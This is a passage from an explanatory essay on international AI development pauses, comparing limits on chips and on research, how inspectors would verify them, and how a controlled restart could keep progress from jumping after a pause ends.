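With its stock of chips frozen, the laboratory can still serve twice as many customers as before the pause, because it can use its research chips for them. But it serves a third fewer than it would have without a pause, which is one drawback of keeping the overhang smaller.

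A limit on research is also hard to verify, because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. Inspectors can check a limit on chips by counting them, although they still have to find hidden ones. The chip limit would have to cover total computing speed, because a company could otherwise more than double its compute by replacing its H100s with the same number of newer chips.

Chip designs could keep improving under a limit on chips, and factories could resume deliveries when it ended. But new chips must be made, delivered and installed before they can do any research, whereas chips that already serve customers can switch to research within days. A limit on chips therefore makes a sudden jump less likely, even if the limit ends abruptly. Such a limit is also harder to agree on, because AI chips have many uses besides frontier research.

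Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, combines training restrictions with a chip inventory. As Gan summarizes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. Training would happen only in audited clusters, and research would become transparent.

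Counting chips would help inspectors find secret projects, but it wouldn't stop the reserve from growing. If compute tripled every year, it would grow 243-fold during the five-year pause. Under the assumptions of the one-year example, laboratories would then make up five years of missed progress in about 1.2 years. That much growth would be extremely expensive, and purchases would probably slow long before 2040. Still, the length of a pause doesn't reliably indicate how much it delays progress unless the agreement also limits the number of chips.

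An agreement could instead control how quickly research restarts. Gan shows that if compute quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat its original path by putting an eighth of its compute into research instead of half. If compute triples, it would need a sixth. In the 100-chip example, the laboratory would return only 50 of its 300 chips to research when the pause ended, then let that number triple each year. Every milestone would arrive a full year late, and progress at each level of capability would be no faster than it would have been without the pause. Inspectors would have to keep checking how laboratories used their chips long after the pause ended, when companies could gain the most by moving the other 250 into research.
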